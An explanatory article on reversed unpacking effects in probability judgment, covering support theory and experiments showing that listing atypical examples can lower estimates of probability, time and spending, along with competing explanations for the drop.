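# Reversed unpacking effects in probability judgment

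## How listing examples is expected to change a judged probability

An unpacking effect is a change in the judged probability of an event that comes from listing some of the ways the event could happen. Psychologists have usually expected a list to raise the estimate, and the best-known experiments found that it does. When the listed examples are unusual or implausible, however, the estimate can fall below the one people give with no list. Researchers call the rise implicit subadditivity, or more plainly the classic unpacking effect, and the fall implicit superadditivity, or the reversed unpacking effect. The difference matters to anyone who asks for or offers an estimate of something that could happen in many ways. For example, an insurer selling cover for hospital treatment can choose whether to name some of the illnesses that lead to it, and someone writing about the risks of artificial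 intelligence can choose whether to spell out several pathways to a catastrophe.

Suppose one group of people judges the probability of "death from a disease" and another judges the probability of "death from pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease", an example from Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai's *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*. The two phrases cover exactly the same deaths. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos, 2009) explains that in ordinary probability theory, an event is a set of possible outcomes and its probability is the sum of their probabilities. The probability should therefore be the same however the event is described, a requirement psychologists call description invariance. One person may still put death from a disease at 60% and another at 90%. But neither should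 change the figure because the wording mentions pneumonia, and if an experimenter assigns the two wordings at random to two large groups, the typical answers should match.

"Death from a disease" is a packed description because it names the event without giving examples. An unpacked description of the same event lists some or all of its members. If the list is incomplete, it needs a catch-all phrase, such as "or any other disease", to cover the whole event. Without the catch-all, "death from pneumonia, diabetes or cirrhosis" is a smaller event than "death from a disease", and a lower estimate for it would be correct. Experimenters often also state the alternative to the event being judged (the focal event), as in "rather than accidental death", so that everyone knows what the focal event is being compared with.

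Listed examples differ in typicality and in support. Typicality is how well people think an example represents its category. A dog, for instance, is a more typical pet than a tarantula. Support is the strength of the evidence a person sees for a described possibility. If people read that a girl has just bought a glass tank and a heat lamp, the possibility that her new pet is a tarantula gains support, but tarantulas don't become more typical pets.

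Support also differs from probability. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, imagine a student who majors in exactly one of economics, political science, psychology or sociology. Learning that the student subscribes to *Time* magazine could strengthen the case for all four majors at once, but their probabilities cannot all rise because they must sum to 100%. Support can rest on hard data, such as a local homicide rate, or on an impression, such as how well someone fits the stereotype of an engineer.

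### Support theory

The expectation that a list raises the estimate has its formal statement in support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set out in *Support Theory* (1994). In this theory people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. For a focal description H and an alternative A, exactly one of which holds, the judged probability of H is

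P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

where s(H) is the support for H and s(A) the support for A. The answer is the focal event's share of all the support in play. Support of 6 against 4 gives 6/10, or 60%. Doubling both numbers changes nothing, since only their ratio counts. Making A the focal event gives 40%, so the two answers sum to 100%.

The theory also constrains what happens to support when a description lists its parts. If H consists of two parts, H1 and H2, that cannot both occur, then

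s(H) ≤ s(H1 or H2) ≤ s(H1) + s(H2)

The inequality on the left applies to lists and means that unpacking a description never lowers its support. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky describe two processes that might raise support, neither of which lowers it. A list may remind people of possibilities they would have overlooked, or it may make possibilities they already had in mind more salient.

If the list adds 1 to the focal event's support of 6, the judged probability rises from 60% to 7/(7 + 4), or about 64%. If it adds nothing, the answer stays at 60%. The answer cannot fall under support theory, because listing examples cannot reduce s(H). The odds, P/(1 − P), equal s(H)/s(A), which rises from 6/4 to 7/4 in the first case. As long as the wording of the alternative stays the same, s(A) stays at 4, so the odds can fall only if s(H) falls. An answer of 56%, for instance, would need s(H) to drop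 from 6 to about 5. Psychologists have proposed amendments to the theory because Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* that listing atypical examples lowered the judged probability.

Within the theory, listing examples of the alternative can lower the focal event's judged probability. If unpacking A raises its support from 4 to 5, the focal event's share falls to 6/11, or about 55%. Someone judging homicide against accidental death would give homicide a lower probability after reading a list of accidents. Tversky and Koehler predicted this and reported evidence for it. This is the classic unpacking effect applied to the alternative, and it is easy to confuse with a reversed effect when a question lists examples of both the focal event and its alternatives.

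### The trial and the homicide

The standard evidence that a list raises the estimate comes from Yuval Rottenstreich and Amos Tversky's *Unpacking, repacking, and anchoring* (1997). In one problem, participants read a short account of a criminal trial. One group judged the probability "that the trial will not result in a guilty verdict". Another group judged the probability of an acquittal or a hung jury (one that cannot agree), rather than a conviction. The second group's median answer was higher. In the other problem, people judged the probability of death from homicide rather than accidental death. The judged probability was higher when the question specified homicide "by an acquaintance or by a stranger".

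Rottenstreich and Tversky explained both results by what the wording brings to mind. People who consider a trial ending without a conviction may think of acquittal and forget that the jury could hang. They may not think of crimes of passion when they read only "homicide", but they do when they read "homicide by an acquaintance".

Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) point out in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* that Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted the classic effect three times and observed it twice, which is limited evidence for a general law. Hadjichristidis and colleagues conclude that the effect is not robust, and that the memory explanation limits how often to expect it, because a list can only remind people of possibilities they would otherwise have missed. Both successful lists also named every part of the event, so these results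 don't show what happens when a description names a few weak examples and covers most of the event with a catch-all such as "or any other".

### Comparing descriptions and adding up parts

The terms subadditivity and superadditivity are used for two different measurements. *Quantum cognition beyond Hilbert space II* (Aerts, Beltran and colleagues, 2016) illustrates both with a question adapted from Rottenstreich and Tversky about the next president of the United States. The implicit measurement compares the probability that the winner is a non-Democrat with the probability that the winner is "an Independent or Republican rather than a Democrat", which describes the same event. The explicit measurement compares the probability of a non-Democrat with the sum of the separate probabilities of an Independent and a Republican.

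A reversed unpacking effect can occur alongside explicit subadditivity, as some invented figures show. Suppose people give 50% to a non-Democrat, 54% to "an Independent or Republican" and, judging each separately, 8% to an Independent and 52% to a Republican. The list has raised the estimate by 4 points, which is a classic unpacking effect. The separate answers sum to 60%, more than either estimate for the whole, which is explicit subadditivity. If the answer to "an Independent or Republican" were instead 45%, with everything else unchanged, the unpacking effect would be reversed, but the separate answers would still sum to more than the whole.

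Explicit effects are generally larger than implicit ones, according to Aerts and colleagues, but they rest on stronger assumptions. Busemeyer and colleagues note that the implicit comparison needs only the order of the answers. The explicit comparison adds answers together, so it assumes that a percentage point means the same thing in each of them. That assumption can fail. For example, someone who never answers below 5% will give ten very rare diseases a total of at least 50%, regardless of how likely they think rare diseases are as a group.

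Sums above 100% are nevertheless common. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky asked 115 Stanford students and staff to judge the majors of college students, each of whom was studying one of four social sciences. Participants knew one course that each student had taken, and they judged the probability of each major separately. The four probabilities should have summed to 100%, but only 7 participants had totals of 100% or less.

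According to support theory, the judged probabilities add up to more than 100% because a person judging economics packs the other three majors into "not economics" and gives them less weight together than they would have separately. If each major has support of 5 and packing halves the support of the other three from 15 to 7.5, economics receives 5/12.5, or 40%. The same calculation for all four majors gives a total of 160%.

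The separate answers can also sum to less than 100%, a result known as explicit superadditivity. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999), in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, identified conditions in which this happens, using questions about freezing points. If two liquids freeze at different temperatures, either the first has the higher freezing point or the second does, so the two probabilities must sum to 100%. Hypothetical answers of 40% and 45% would sum to only 85%.

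Macchi and colleagues attribute the shortfall to differences in how people gather supporting evidence and to a tendency to give little thought to the statement they are not judging. A person who knows nothing about either liquid may find no reason to think that the first freezes at a higher temperature than the second, and so answer below 50%, without considering that there is just as little reason to think the second does.

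This is a problem for support theory, whose formula makes two opposed answers sum to exactly 100%. Brenner and Koehler (1999) report in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* that two-way judgments typically do sum to 100%, and they cite the work of Macchi and colleagues among the exceptions. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski take the shortfall as independent support for their finding that listing unlikely examples can lower an estimate. Both results involve possibilities for which people see little evidence, but the support is indirect, because a low total across separate questions does not show that adding a weak example to one question would lower the answer to it.

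### Alternatives and steps

Adding alternatives to a description can raise its probability, whereas adding steps can lower it. A city may lose its electricity because of a storm, a fault at a power station or a cyberattack. These are alternatives, joined by "or", and the probability that at least one of them occurs can never be lower than the probability of any one alone. A single pathway is a chain of steps joined by "and". For example, a storm brings down a power line, the neighbouring line overloads, and the operators fail to contain the fault. If the storm damage has a probability of 20%, and each later step a probability of 50% given what came before, the whole chain has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%. A further step can only lower that figure or leave it unchanged.

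People break both rules. In a famous problem, participants read about Linda, a liberal philosophy student from Berkeley, and judge what she is doing later in life. Busemeyer and colleagues report that 85% of 142 participants, choosing between two options, thought it more likely that Linda was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. They also give the mean judgments from a 1984 experiment by Morier and Borgida, in which participants judged four statements about her:

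| Statement about Linda | Mean judged probability |
|---|---|
| Feminist | 83% |
| Feminist or bank teller | 60% |
| Feminist and bank teller | 36% |
| Bank teller | 26% |

The 36% is too high, since Linda cannot be both a feminist and a bank teller without being a bank teller. The 60% is too low, since she is "a feminist or a bank teller" whenever she is a feminist. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, concluded from two studies that errors with "or" are very common. Reading "A or B" as "A or B, but not both" might have made a lower answer correct, but they found that this reading did not account for the errors.

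The 60% resembles a reversed unpacking effect, because the answer is lower when an unlikely alternative is mentioned. But "feminist" and "feminist or bank teller" are different events, and the second should be at least as probable because it includes the first. In an unpacking experiment, both descriptions cover the same event, so the answers should be equal.

Lists of alternatives often contain steps as well, since each item may itself be a chain of events. Adding detail to an item makes that pathway less probable, so a reader is right to lower the estimate for it. The estimate for the whole event should not change, however, if the list includes a catch-all. "A storm that brings down two lines in one night, or any other cause" covers the same power cuts as "any cause", because "any other cause" includes the storms that the added detail excludes.

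## Experiments in which unlikely examples lowered the estimate

The trial and homicide problems used lists that named every part of the event. In *Opening Pandora's box* (1999), a conference paper on what they called selective unpacking, Hadjichristidis, Stibel, Sloman and colleagues instead named two unlikely examples and covered the rest with a catch-all. Students judged "death from a natural cause" more probable than "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause", although both phrases cover the same deaths.

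Asthma and flu are ordinary causes of death, but cancer and heart disease probably come to mind more readily when people think about natural deaths, and they give more reason to expect that a death will be natural. An example may therefore lower an estimate by being weaker than the ones people would have thought of without a list, even if it is not far-fetched.

Hadjichristidis and colleagues described this result in 2001 and reported finding it again in follow-up studies. Listing atypical examples had consistently lowered estimates for novel categories, and listing typical examples had consistently failed to raise them. The researchers gave no figures for these earlier studies but gave detailed results for a new experiment.

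### The girl who might hate horses

The new experiment had 162 first-year students, 76 at the University of Durham in England and 86 at the University of North Carolina at Greensboro. Each received a booklet of eight questions, one of which was about Sarah, a happy and energetic eight-year-old who loves playing with her stuffed animals. One group read the packed version and judged how likely it was that Sarah hates some types of pets, as opposed to loving all pets. A second group judged how likely it was that she hates "tarantulas or some other types of pets", and a third group judged how likely it was that she hates "horses or some other types of pets". If Sarah hates any type of pet, all three descriptions are true, so the answers should match.

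The category in this question is pets that Sarah might hate, not pets in general. A tarantula is an unusual pet but a typical example of a pet that a child would hate, whereas a horse is an atypical example. After the probability questions, the students rated how representative the examples were. For one of the eight questions, the ratings were the opposite of what the experimenters expected, so the experimenters excluded it and reported results for the other seven.

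Before answering the packed question, two more groups spent a minute studying a list of words for a later memory test. The list included "tarantulas" for one group and "horses" for the other. This procedure, called priming, brings an example to mind without including it in the question.

| What the students saw | Mean judged probability |
|---|---|
| No example | 56.2% |
| Typical example in the question | 57.3% |
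| Atypical example in the question | 44.6% |
| Typical example in an earlier word list | 55.1% |
| Atypical example in an earlier word list | 55.0% |

An atypical example in the question lowered the mean probability estimate by 11.6 percentage points, while a typical one made almost no difference. With the atypical example, the odds fell from about 1.28 to about 0.81. By support theory's formula, the focal events therefore lost more than a third of their support, which contradicts the theory.

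The results from the priming groups suggest that the example had to be in the question to lower the estimate. Students who had just studied a word list that included horses gave a mean estimate of 55.0%, close to the mean with no example. If thinking of horses were enough to lower the estimate, their mean should have been lower. The reminder did not raise the estimate either, as it might have if people had overlooked horses and then counted them as an extra possibility. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the drop itself because it rests on finding no difference. The students may not have connected the word list with the later question, and the paper reports no memory test results or other evidence that they had horses in mind when they answered.

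Hadjichristidis and colleagues analysed their results by participants, to assess whether they would recur with other people, and by items, to assess whether they would recur with other questions. The drop from the packed description to the atypical list was statistically significant in both analyses, but more clearly by participants (t(61) = 3.27, p < .005) than by items (t(6) = 2.51, p < .05). The participant result corresponds to a gap of roughly 0.8 standard deviations between the two groups, which is large by the usual conventions in psychology. The item result implies that the drop had a standard deviation of about 12 points across the seven questions, as large as the average drop, so some questions probably showed little or no effect.

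The conclusion about priming depends even more on which questions the experimenters chose. It requires the gap between typical and atypical examples to be larger when they appear in the question than when they appear in the word list. That difference was significant by participants (p < .005) but not by items (p < .14). Typical examples may also raise estimates. In the analysis by items, the rise was only 1.1 points, but it was consistent enough across the seven questions to approach significance (p < .06).

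Even a perfectly consistent drop in the estimate would not show whether the horse's low typicality or its low support was responsible. A horse is a poor example of a hated pet (low typicality), and there is little reason to think that Sarah hates horses (low support).

### Typicality and support

Sloman and colleagues (2004) proposed that people who read a list think mainly about the listed examples, perhaps in place of the ones they would have thought of on their own. Typical examples should then leave the estimate unchanged, because people would have thought of them anyway. Atypical examples should lower the estimate if they have less support than the examples they replace, and raise it if they have more.

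For example, a girl with a new glass tank and heat lamp should seem more likely to bring home "a tarantula or any other pet" this week than "a pet". Support theory also allows the longer description to get a higher estimate, so only a lower one would count against the theory.

One question was about the probability that a businessman does business with a European country, unpacked as "England, France, or some other European country". The experimenters found that typical examples had no effect on the estimate, while atypical ones lowered it. One list that lowered the estimate was "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease". None of these diseases is obscure, which again suggests that ordinary examples can lower an estimate if better ones are available.

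The evidence for a rise is less direct. The abstract of the 2004 paper reports no effect with typical examples and a fall with atypical ones, but it doesn't mention a rise. Hadjichristidis and colleagues write in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* that the 2004 experiments supported all three predictions. Hadjichristidis worked on both papers.

### Estimates of time

Research on how long people expect tasks to take also tests for reversed unpacking, and gives detailed figures for changes in both directions. In a 2004 study, Kruger and Evans found that people expected their Christmas shopping to take more days if they first listed the people they planned to buy gifts for, a result similar to the classic unpacking effect. *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* (Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, 2014) tested whether the effect would reverse if the list named only minor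 parts of the task. The parts of a task are steps a person has to complete, whereas causes of death are alternatives, but mentioning a step should still not change the estimate for the whole task.

In the first study, 152 undergraduates at the University of Trento in Italy looked at a formatted dictionary definition of "morphology" and an unformatted copy. They estimated how many minutes they would need to make the copy match. One group read that the work included adding italics and boldface, among other things. Another read that it included adding special phonetic characters, which people in a separate test had judged slower and harder. A third group read no examples.

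The second study asked 101 students to imagine preparing for a date. It was noon, they had just been jogging, and the other person would pick them up at 7 pm. One group estimated how long it would take to take off their shoes and jogging clothes "and do everything else" they needed to do. For another group, the question instead named the last step, putting on the clothes and shoes they had selected. Students rarely listed either step when they described the task in their own words, so Hadjichristidis and colleagues treated both as atypical. The third study used the same story with 125 new students and two typical steps, taking a shower and getting dressed.

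| Task and listed steps | Short or late step listed | No step listed | Long or early step listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting a document, short or long step | 6.3 minutes | 9.7 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| Preparing for a date, atypical late or early step | 48.8 minutes | 57.8 minutes | 74.5 minutes |
| Preparing for a date, typical late or early step | 58.1 minutes | 49.3 minutes | 65.2 minutes |

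The formatting estimates are adjusted for how skilled the students thought they were with computers. The date estimates weight men and women equally, although most of the students were women.

The formatting task provides the best evidence of a reversal. Mentioning italics and boldface cut the average estimate by about a third compared with the group given no examples, a statistically significant difference. Mentioning special characters raised the estimate, but not significantly. The result fits the idea that a list draws attention to the listed parts, with the length of a step playing the role of support. Hadjichristidis and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that people start from the time they would need for the listed step and adjust upwards too little. They also report no test of whether adding italics is an atypical part of formatting a document.

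Starting from a short step cannot easily explain the results for the date, because taking clothes off and putting them on are similar activities. Their position in the task seems to matter instead. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that the listed step is a reference point, and that people imagine what comes after it more fully than what comes before. They would then imagine the task more fully when the listed step is the first one than when it is the last, because nearly the whole task comes after the first step.

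The students' lists of activities support part of this explanation. Those who had read about the last step did not forget the earlier ones. They listed more activities on average than the group with no examples (4.6 against 3.7) but allowed less time for each (8.7 minutes against 12.9). In a follow-up with 67 people at the University of Leeds, those who read about the first step rated how fully they had pictured the task at 7.3 on an 11-point scale, compared with 5.6 for those who read about the last step. Diseases in a list do not follow one another like the steps of a task, so this mechanism probably does not apply to most probability questions.

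Some students may not have thought of undressing as part of preparing for a date, so the first list may have added a step to the task. This can explain only a small part of the rise, because students who mentioned undressing allowed about 4 minutes for it, while the group that read about it gave estimates nearly 17 minutes longer than the group with no examples.

The difference from the group with no examples is less certain for the date task than for the formatting task. The groups that read about the first and last steps gave significantly different estimates, but the paper reports no significant difference between either of them and the group with no examples. The study therefore shows that the choice of step affected the estimate, but not that the late step lowered it.

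The third study found no significant differences, as predicted for typical steps. But both groups that read examples gave higher average estimates than the group that read none. The difference was about 16 minutes for the group that read about taking a shower, almost the same as for the atypical early step. With roughly 40 students in each group and widely scattered answers, the study could easily have missed a real increase.

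### Estimates of spending

*Effects of Unpacking in Spending Predictions* (Hadjichristidis, Pillai and Burman, 2017) applied the same idea to money. It compared descriptions such as "monthly spending on groceries" and "monthly spending on meat and other groceries", which cover the same purchases. Hadjichristidis and colleagues report in *Diversity Effects* that the results followed the pattern Sloman and colleagues had predicted for probabilities. The study appeared as an extended abstract of a 2016 conference talk, not a full paper, so it carries less weight than the work on time.

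In *Bigger Not Better* (2014), participants predicted their spending for a week, a weekend, a vacation or an event of their own choosing, and later reported what they had spent. Unpacking their expected expenses, or thinking about them in detail, raised their predictions in every study. This made predictions more accurate where people otherwise underestimated their spending, but too high where they were otherwise right on average.

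These rises are hard to reconcile with the prediction that typical examples make no difference, since the expenses people expect are presumably typical. The effect may depend on how much of the total the list covers. Someone who goes through a week's expected expenses accounts for much of the budget, while "meat and other groceries" names one item and groups the rest under a general label.

The results of *Understanding and Neutralizing the Expense Prediction Bias* are closer to the prediction. In a nationally representative sample of just over 1,000 US consumers, participants who thought of reasons why their expenses might resemble those of a typical week made predictions that did not differ from a control group's, but bringing atypical expenses to mind raised predictions. The typical reasons apparently added nothing to what people were already thinking about, and unusual expenses tend to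 make a week more costly. However, the participants came up with the reasons themselves, and the study did not test whether small, atypical expenses would lower a prediction.

### Replications and remaining doubts

A small group of researchers produced most of the evidence for the reversed unpacking effect. Hadjichristidis and Sloman both worked on the 1999, 2001 and 2004 papers, and Hadjichristidis also worked on the research into time and spending. In the 2001 experiment, the comparison between the packed description and the atypical list involved 63 students and seven questions. The samples for the time estimates were somewhat larger but were also mostly students. None of this in itself makes the effect doubtful, but an estimate from a small sample can easily be too high, so the drop of 11.6 points is a rough guide to the effect's size.

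Tomlinson (2007) independently replicated the findings of Sloman and colleagues in the first of three experiments in *The Role of Part-Set Cuing and Retrieval Induced Forgetting in Subjective Probability*, a University of Maryland thesis. Participants also generated examples, which suggested that some of them may have misunderstood the question. For instance, someone who reads "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" as a question about respiratory illness would be right to give a lower estimate. The replication therefore strengthens the case that atypical lists lower estimates, but not the case that the lower estimates are errors.

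Tomlinson also found, in the third experiment, that the effect did not appear with small judgment sets, which contain only a few possibilities. This makes sense if the effect depends on what people leave out, because people can easily keep three possible winners in mind, whatever the question mentions, but not every disease. Hadjichristidis and colleagues likewise chose large categories for their study of diverse lists, following the 2004 paper, to make it difficult for people to think of every member.

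In a pilot experiment from that study, 86 Italian participants judged the probability of 12 events on an 11-point scale. One event was a randomly chosen person going on vacation in a European country. Some participants read a packed description, with no examples. Others read an unpacked description that listed either similar examples ("Switzerland, Germany, Austria, or some other European country") or more diverse ones (Portugal, Ireland and Austria). The mean judgment was 5.93 with similar examples, 6.51 with diverse examples, and in between with no examples.

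The researchers matched the two lists for typicality and probability, so neither property easily explains the gap between them. Larger experiments with 131 and 494 participants found the same gap. The comparison between giving a list and giving none is much less reliable, because only 30 people saw the packed descriptions and the researchers had made no prediction about it. If that result is correct, whether a list raises or lowers an estimate depends partly on how the examples fit together, and three reasonable examples of the same kind could lower it.

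*The unpacking effect in decision making and judgment* (2015), a review of about 20 years of research, described the classic effect as robust across fields such as medicine and economics, but did not settle whether unpacking raises or lowers estimates. Part of the disagreement may come from mixing implicit and explicit measurements, since the review defines the unpacking effect by adding up separate judgments of the parts.

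A replication of a related effect shows why the choice of questions matters. Fox and Rottenstreich found in 2003 that when people know little, wording can influence how they divide up the possibilities. Their answers move towards 1/2 if the wording suggests two possibilities (the event happens or it does not), and towards 1/n if it suggests a larger number, n. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* repeated this work as a Registered Report, meaning that a journal reviewed the study plan before the researchers collected the data. In the first part of the replication, the effect appeared for a question about the weather but not for one about business. A question about a sports competition gave mixed results, depending on the statistical test. The reversed unpacking effect could be just as uneven, since the drop seems to have varied considerably across the seven questions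 in the 2001 experiment.

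## Whether unlikely examples replace better ones, dilute them or change the question

Researchers have considered three main explanations for why listing unlikely examples of an event lowers estimates of its probability. The first is replacement, in which the listed examples take the place of better ones that people would otherwise have thought of. The second is averaging, in which people still think of the better examples but judge the event by the average strength of all its examples, so the weak ones lower the estimate. The third is changed meaning, in which people take the list as a clue that the asker has a narrower category in mind. The lower estimate is an error under the first two explanations, because the event is the same with or without the list, but not under the third, because people are answering a different question.

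### One list under different rules

Suppose that people who read "death from a disease" think of three typical diseases with support of 3, 2 and 1, and that the alternative has support of 4. Their answer should be 6/10, or 60%. A longer version of the question lists three atypical diseases, with support of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, before "or any other disease". The new answer depends on how people combine these diseases with the typical ones.

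| Rule | Support for the focal event | Support for the alternative | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | 4 | 60% |
| Summing | 6 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 7 | 4 | 64% |
| Replacement | 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 2 = 3 | 4 | 43% |
| Averaging | 7/6, or about 1.17 | 4/3, or about 1.33 | 47% |

Summing is the rule closest to support theory. The listed diseases add 1 to the total, so the estimate rises.

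Replacement follows from what Sloman and colleagues call narrow interpretation. People take "a disease" to mean the typical diseases, and they take the longer description to mean mainly the diseases it lists. The catch-all prompts them to think of some others, but not all the ones they would have thought of without a list. In the table, the catch-all keeps 2 of the original 6.

That 2 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. The answer would be 7/11, the same as under summing, if the catch-all brought back all three typical diseases, and 1/5 if it brought back none. The estimate falls whenever the list removes more support than it adds, which here means more than 1. Replacement can therefore fit a drop of almost any size, and the only way to check it is to find out what people were thinking of.

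Listing unlikely examples could make better ones harder to recall. *Memory and Probability* (Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues, 2023) proposes a model in which people judge a probability by recalling instances, and recalling some instances interferes with recalling others. In this model, breaking a category into parts usually raises the estimate, because instances of a narrow category are easier to recall than instances of a broad one. To explain the lower estimates that Sloman and colleagues found with "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease", a footnote suggests extending the model so that an atypical cue such as "cirrhosis" focuses attention on a few diseases and interferes with recall of more common ones. Because the extension was suggested to explain a known result, it shows that replacement is plausible but does not test it.

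Under averaging, people keep all six diseases in mind, with total support of 7 and average support of 7/6. If the alternative's support of 4 also comes from three causes, its average is 4/3, and the estimate is 47%. Without the list, the averages would be 2 and 4/3, which gives the same 60% as summing. Any added disease with support below 2 lowers the estimate. Adding just one with support of 1.5 to the three typical diseases would lower it to 58%, even though that disease has more support than the weakest of the three.

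Averaging ignores how many ways an event can happen, which makes it a poor rule for estimating frequencies. If ten diseases and one kind of accident each have support of 1, summing gives disease a probability of 10/11, or 91%, while averaging gives it 50%.

In 2001, Hadjichristidis and colleagues described replacement and averaging as small changes that would let support theory account for the drop. They also suggested allowing negative support, so that an unlikely example would count against the event. In that case, the three listed diseases would need a combined support of −3 to lower the answer to 43%.

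### Averaging in judgments of similarity

The best evidence that people sometimes average comes from a problem without a catch-all. *Similarity between hypotheses and evidence* (Rottenstreich, Brenner and Sood, 1999) found that some descriptions joined by "or" had less support than one of their parts. In one problem, participants read that Linda was outspoken, socially conscious and single. "Linda is a journalist" had more support than "Linda is a journalist or a realtor".

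Summing cannot produce this result. If "journalist" has support of 5 and "realtor" has 1, adding "realtor" raises the sum to 6 but lowers the average to 3. Replacement does not easily explain the result either, because the longer description names the better example, so people don't have to remember it.

However, "journalist" and "journalist or realtor" are different events. The result shows that a weak alternative can dilute a strong one in this kind of judgment, but not that dilution causes the drop when two descriptions cover the same event.

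The effect did not appear when people judged a whole class, for example by estimating the probability that a randomly selected American is a journalist. Hadjichristidis and colleagues therefore suggested that people average when they judge how well a description fits a person or a category, and sum when they estimate how often something happens. In the trial problem, people might estimate how often juries acquit and how often they fail to reach a verdict, then add the two. When judging whether Sarah hates "horses or some other types of pets", they might instead consider how well horses fit the description of a happy child who loves her stuffed animals.

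This proposal fits the question about Sarah better than the questions about causes of death. Deaths from asthma or pneumonia can be counted, so people should add them up, and listing the diseases should not lower the estimate. The proposal can explain those results only if people judged each disease by how well it matched their idea of a fatal illness and gave little thought to how many people die of it.

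People rely on similarity even when asked about probability. In the experiment reported in *How alike is it versus how likely is it*, participants read brief descriptions of cases and ranked seven categories, some of which included others, as South America includes Brazil. They often ranked the narrower category above the broader one, although a person cannot be more likely to come from Brazil than from South America.

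The rankings used four criteria: probability, willingness to bet, prediction and suitability. Putting Brazil first is not a mistake for prediction, because a more specific prediction is more informative, or for suitability, which has no formal rule. This order was equally common on all four criteria. It should have been less common for probability and betting if people had understood the probability question and answered it logically. The result supports judgment by similarity, which averaging depends on, but it doesn't show that people average.

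### The list as a clue to the question

In ordinary conversation, people assume that a speaker has a reason for mentioning something. Ryzhova describes in a doctoral dissertation how listeners who notice redundant information imagine a situation in which it would be worth mentioning. For example, if a story about a visit to a restaurant mentions that someone ate there, listeners may infer that this person does not usually eat at restaurants.

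Asthma is equally redundant in "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause", since natural causes already include it. A reader who looks for a reason it was mentioned may decide that the question is about illnesses that affect breathing. In the worked example, someone might read "any other disease" as "any other disease of that kind". If the unlisted diseases of that kind have support of 2, the answer is 3/7, or 43%, the same as under replacement. Under replacement, though, a reader who forgot one of the typical diseases would still agree that a death from it counts, while under changed meaning the reader would say that it doesn't.

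Looking for a reason why the question mentions an unlikely example could also raise an estimate. Someone asked whether Sarah hates horses may suspect that the asker knows she had a bad experience with one. A change in the question's meaning therefore explains a lower estimate only if readers interpret the category more narrowly.

Hadjichristidis and colleagues replied to this objection in 2001 by pointing to the stated alternative. They had asked how likely Sarah was to hate horses or some other types of pets "as opposed to loving all pets". If she loves horses but hates tarantulas, she does not love all pets, so tarantulas must count. The reply is sound for people who read the whole question and use the alternative to interpret it, but the wording cannot ensure that they do, and some participants in Tomlinson's replication may have misread the question.

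In the same reply, Hadjichristidis and colleagues accepted that listing examples may affect how people interpret a category, but argued that an atypical example broadens the interpretation. Broadening a category cannot make it less probable, so broadening alone would not justify a lower answer. It can explain the drop only if people also use another rule, such as averaging, under which the newly included examples dilute the others.

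### Similar and diverse lists

The most direct test of whether examples change the meaning of a question is in *Diversity Effects*, where Hadjichristidis and colleagues compared lists of similar examples with lists of diverse ones. For one of the 12 questions, one group judged the probability that a randomly chosen Italian businessman would travel in the next month to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". Another group read "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki" in place of the three eastern cities.

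The researchers matched the examples in pairs, using students' ratings on seven-point scales. Budapest, for instance, scored 3.61 for typicality and 3.08 for probability, and Marseilles scored 3.67 and 3.20. Some pairs were less even. Among Mother's Day presents, a watch scored 4.17 for typicality and chocolate scored 5.17, which gave the diverse list an advantage.

When the matching works, the three listed examples have about the same total and average support in both versions, so neither adding nor averaging their support would produce different answers. Any difference has to come from the other possibilities people think of, how they understand the category, or how the examples work as a set.

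The researchers expected diverse lists to get higher estimates because of a finding about inductive arguments. "Tigers, chimps and mice have a left aortic arch, so animals do" seems stronger than the same argument about tigers, lions and jaguars. The usual explanation is that the more varied animals cover the category better. Coverage is the average similarity between each animal that comes to mind and the closest animal on the list. If cats, monkeys and squirrels come to mind, their similarities to the closest of the three big cats might be 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, for an average of 0.5. With tigers, chimps and mice on the list, each similarity might be 0.9, raising the average to 0.9.

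The research had 1,115 participants in four experiments, the first of which had two parts. Participants gave higher estimates for diverse lists in every comparison. The effect size in the table, Cohen's d, is the difference between the two groups' mean estimates divided by the standard deviation of the estimates.

| Experiment | People compared | Gap in favour of the diverse list | Effect size (d) |
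|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, twelve questions each | 56 | 5.8 percentage points | 0.61 |
| 1b, twelve questions each | 131 | 5.0 percentage points | 0.43 |
| 3, one question each | 494 | 5.4 percentage points | 0.23 |
| 4, a lottery | 297 | 0.30 points on a six-point scale | 0.26 |

The effect size (d) fell by more than half between the first and third rows, but the gap in percentage points hardly changed. In Experiments 1a and 1b, each person's score was an average of 12 answers, which reduced random variation. In Experiment 3 it was a single answer, so scores varied more and a similar gap produced a smaller d. A gap of about 5 points is a reasonable summary of all three experiments.

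The effect was also fairly consistent across questions. It went in the expected direction for 9 of the 12 questions in Experiment 1a and 10 in Experiment 1b, and no question was an exception in both.

### Whether readers understood the category differently

Experiment 2 tested whether people who read similar examples understood the category more narrowly. The 102 participants read predictions that a man named Paolo had made about a woman named Maria, such as that she went on vacation to "Austria, Germany, Switzerland or some other European country". They then saw five statements about what Maria had done and said whether each one supported the prediction. A reader who thought Paolo meant only countries near the Alps should have said that a vacation in Spain did not support his prediction.

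Participants who read similar examples classified all five statements correctly for an average of 9.62 of the 12 predictions, compared with 10.57 for those who read diverse examples. The difference was statistically significant (p = .003, d = 0.61), so the lists changed what some people thought the categories included.

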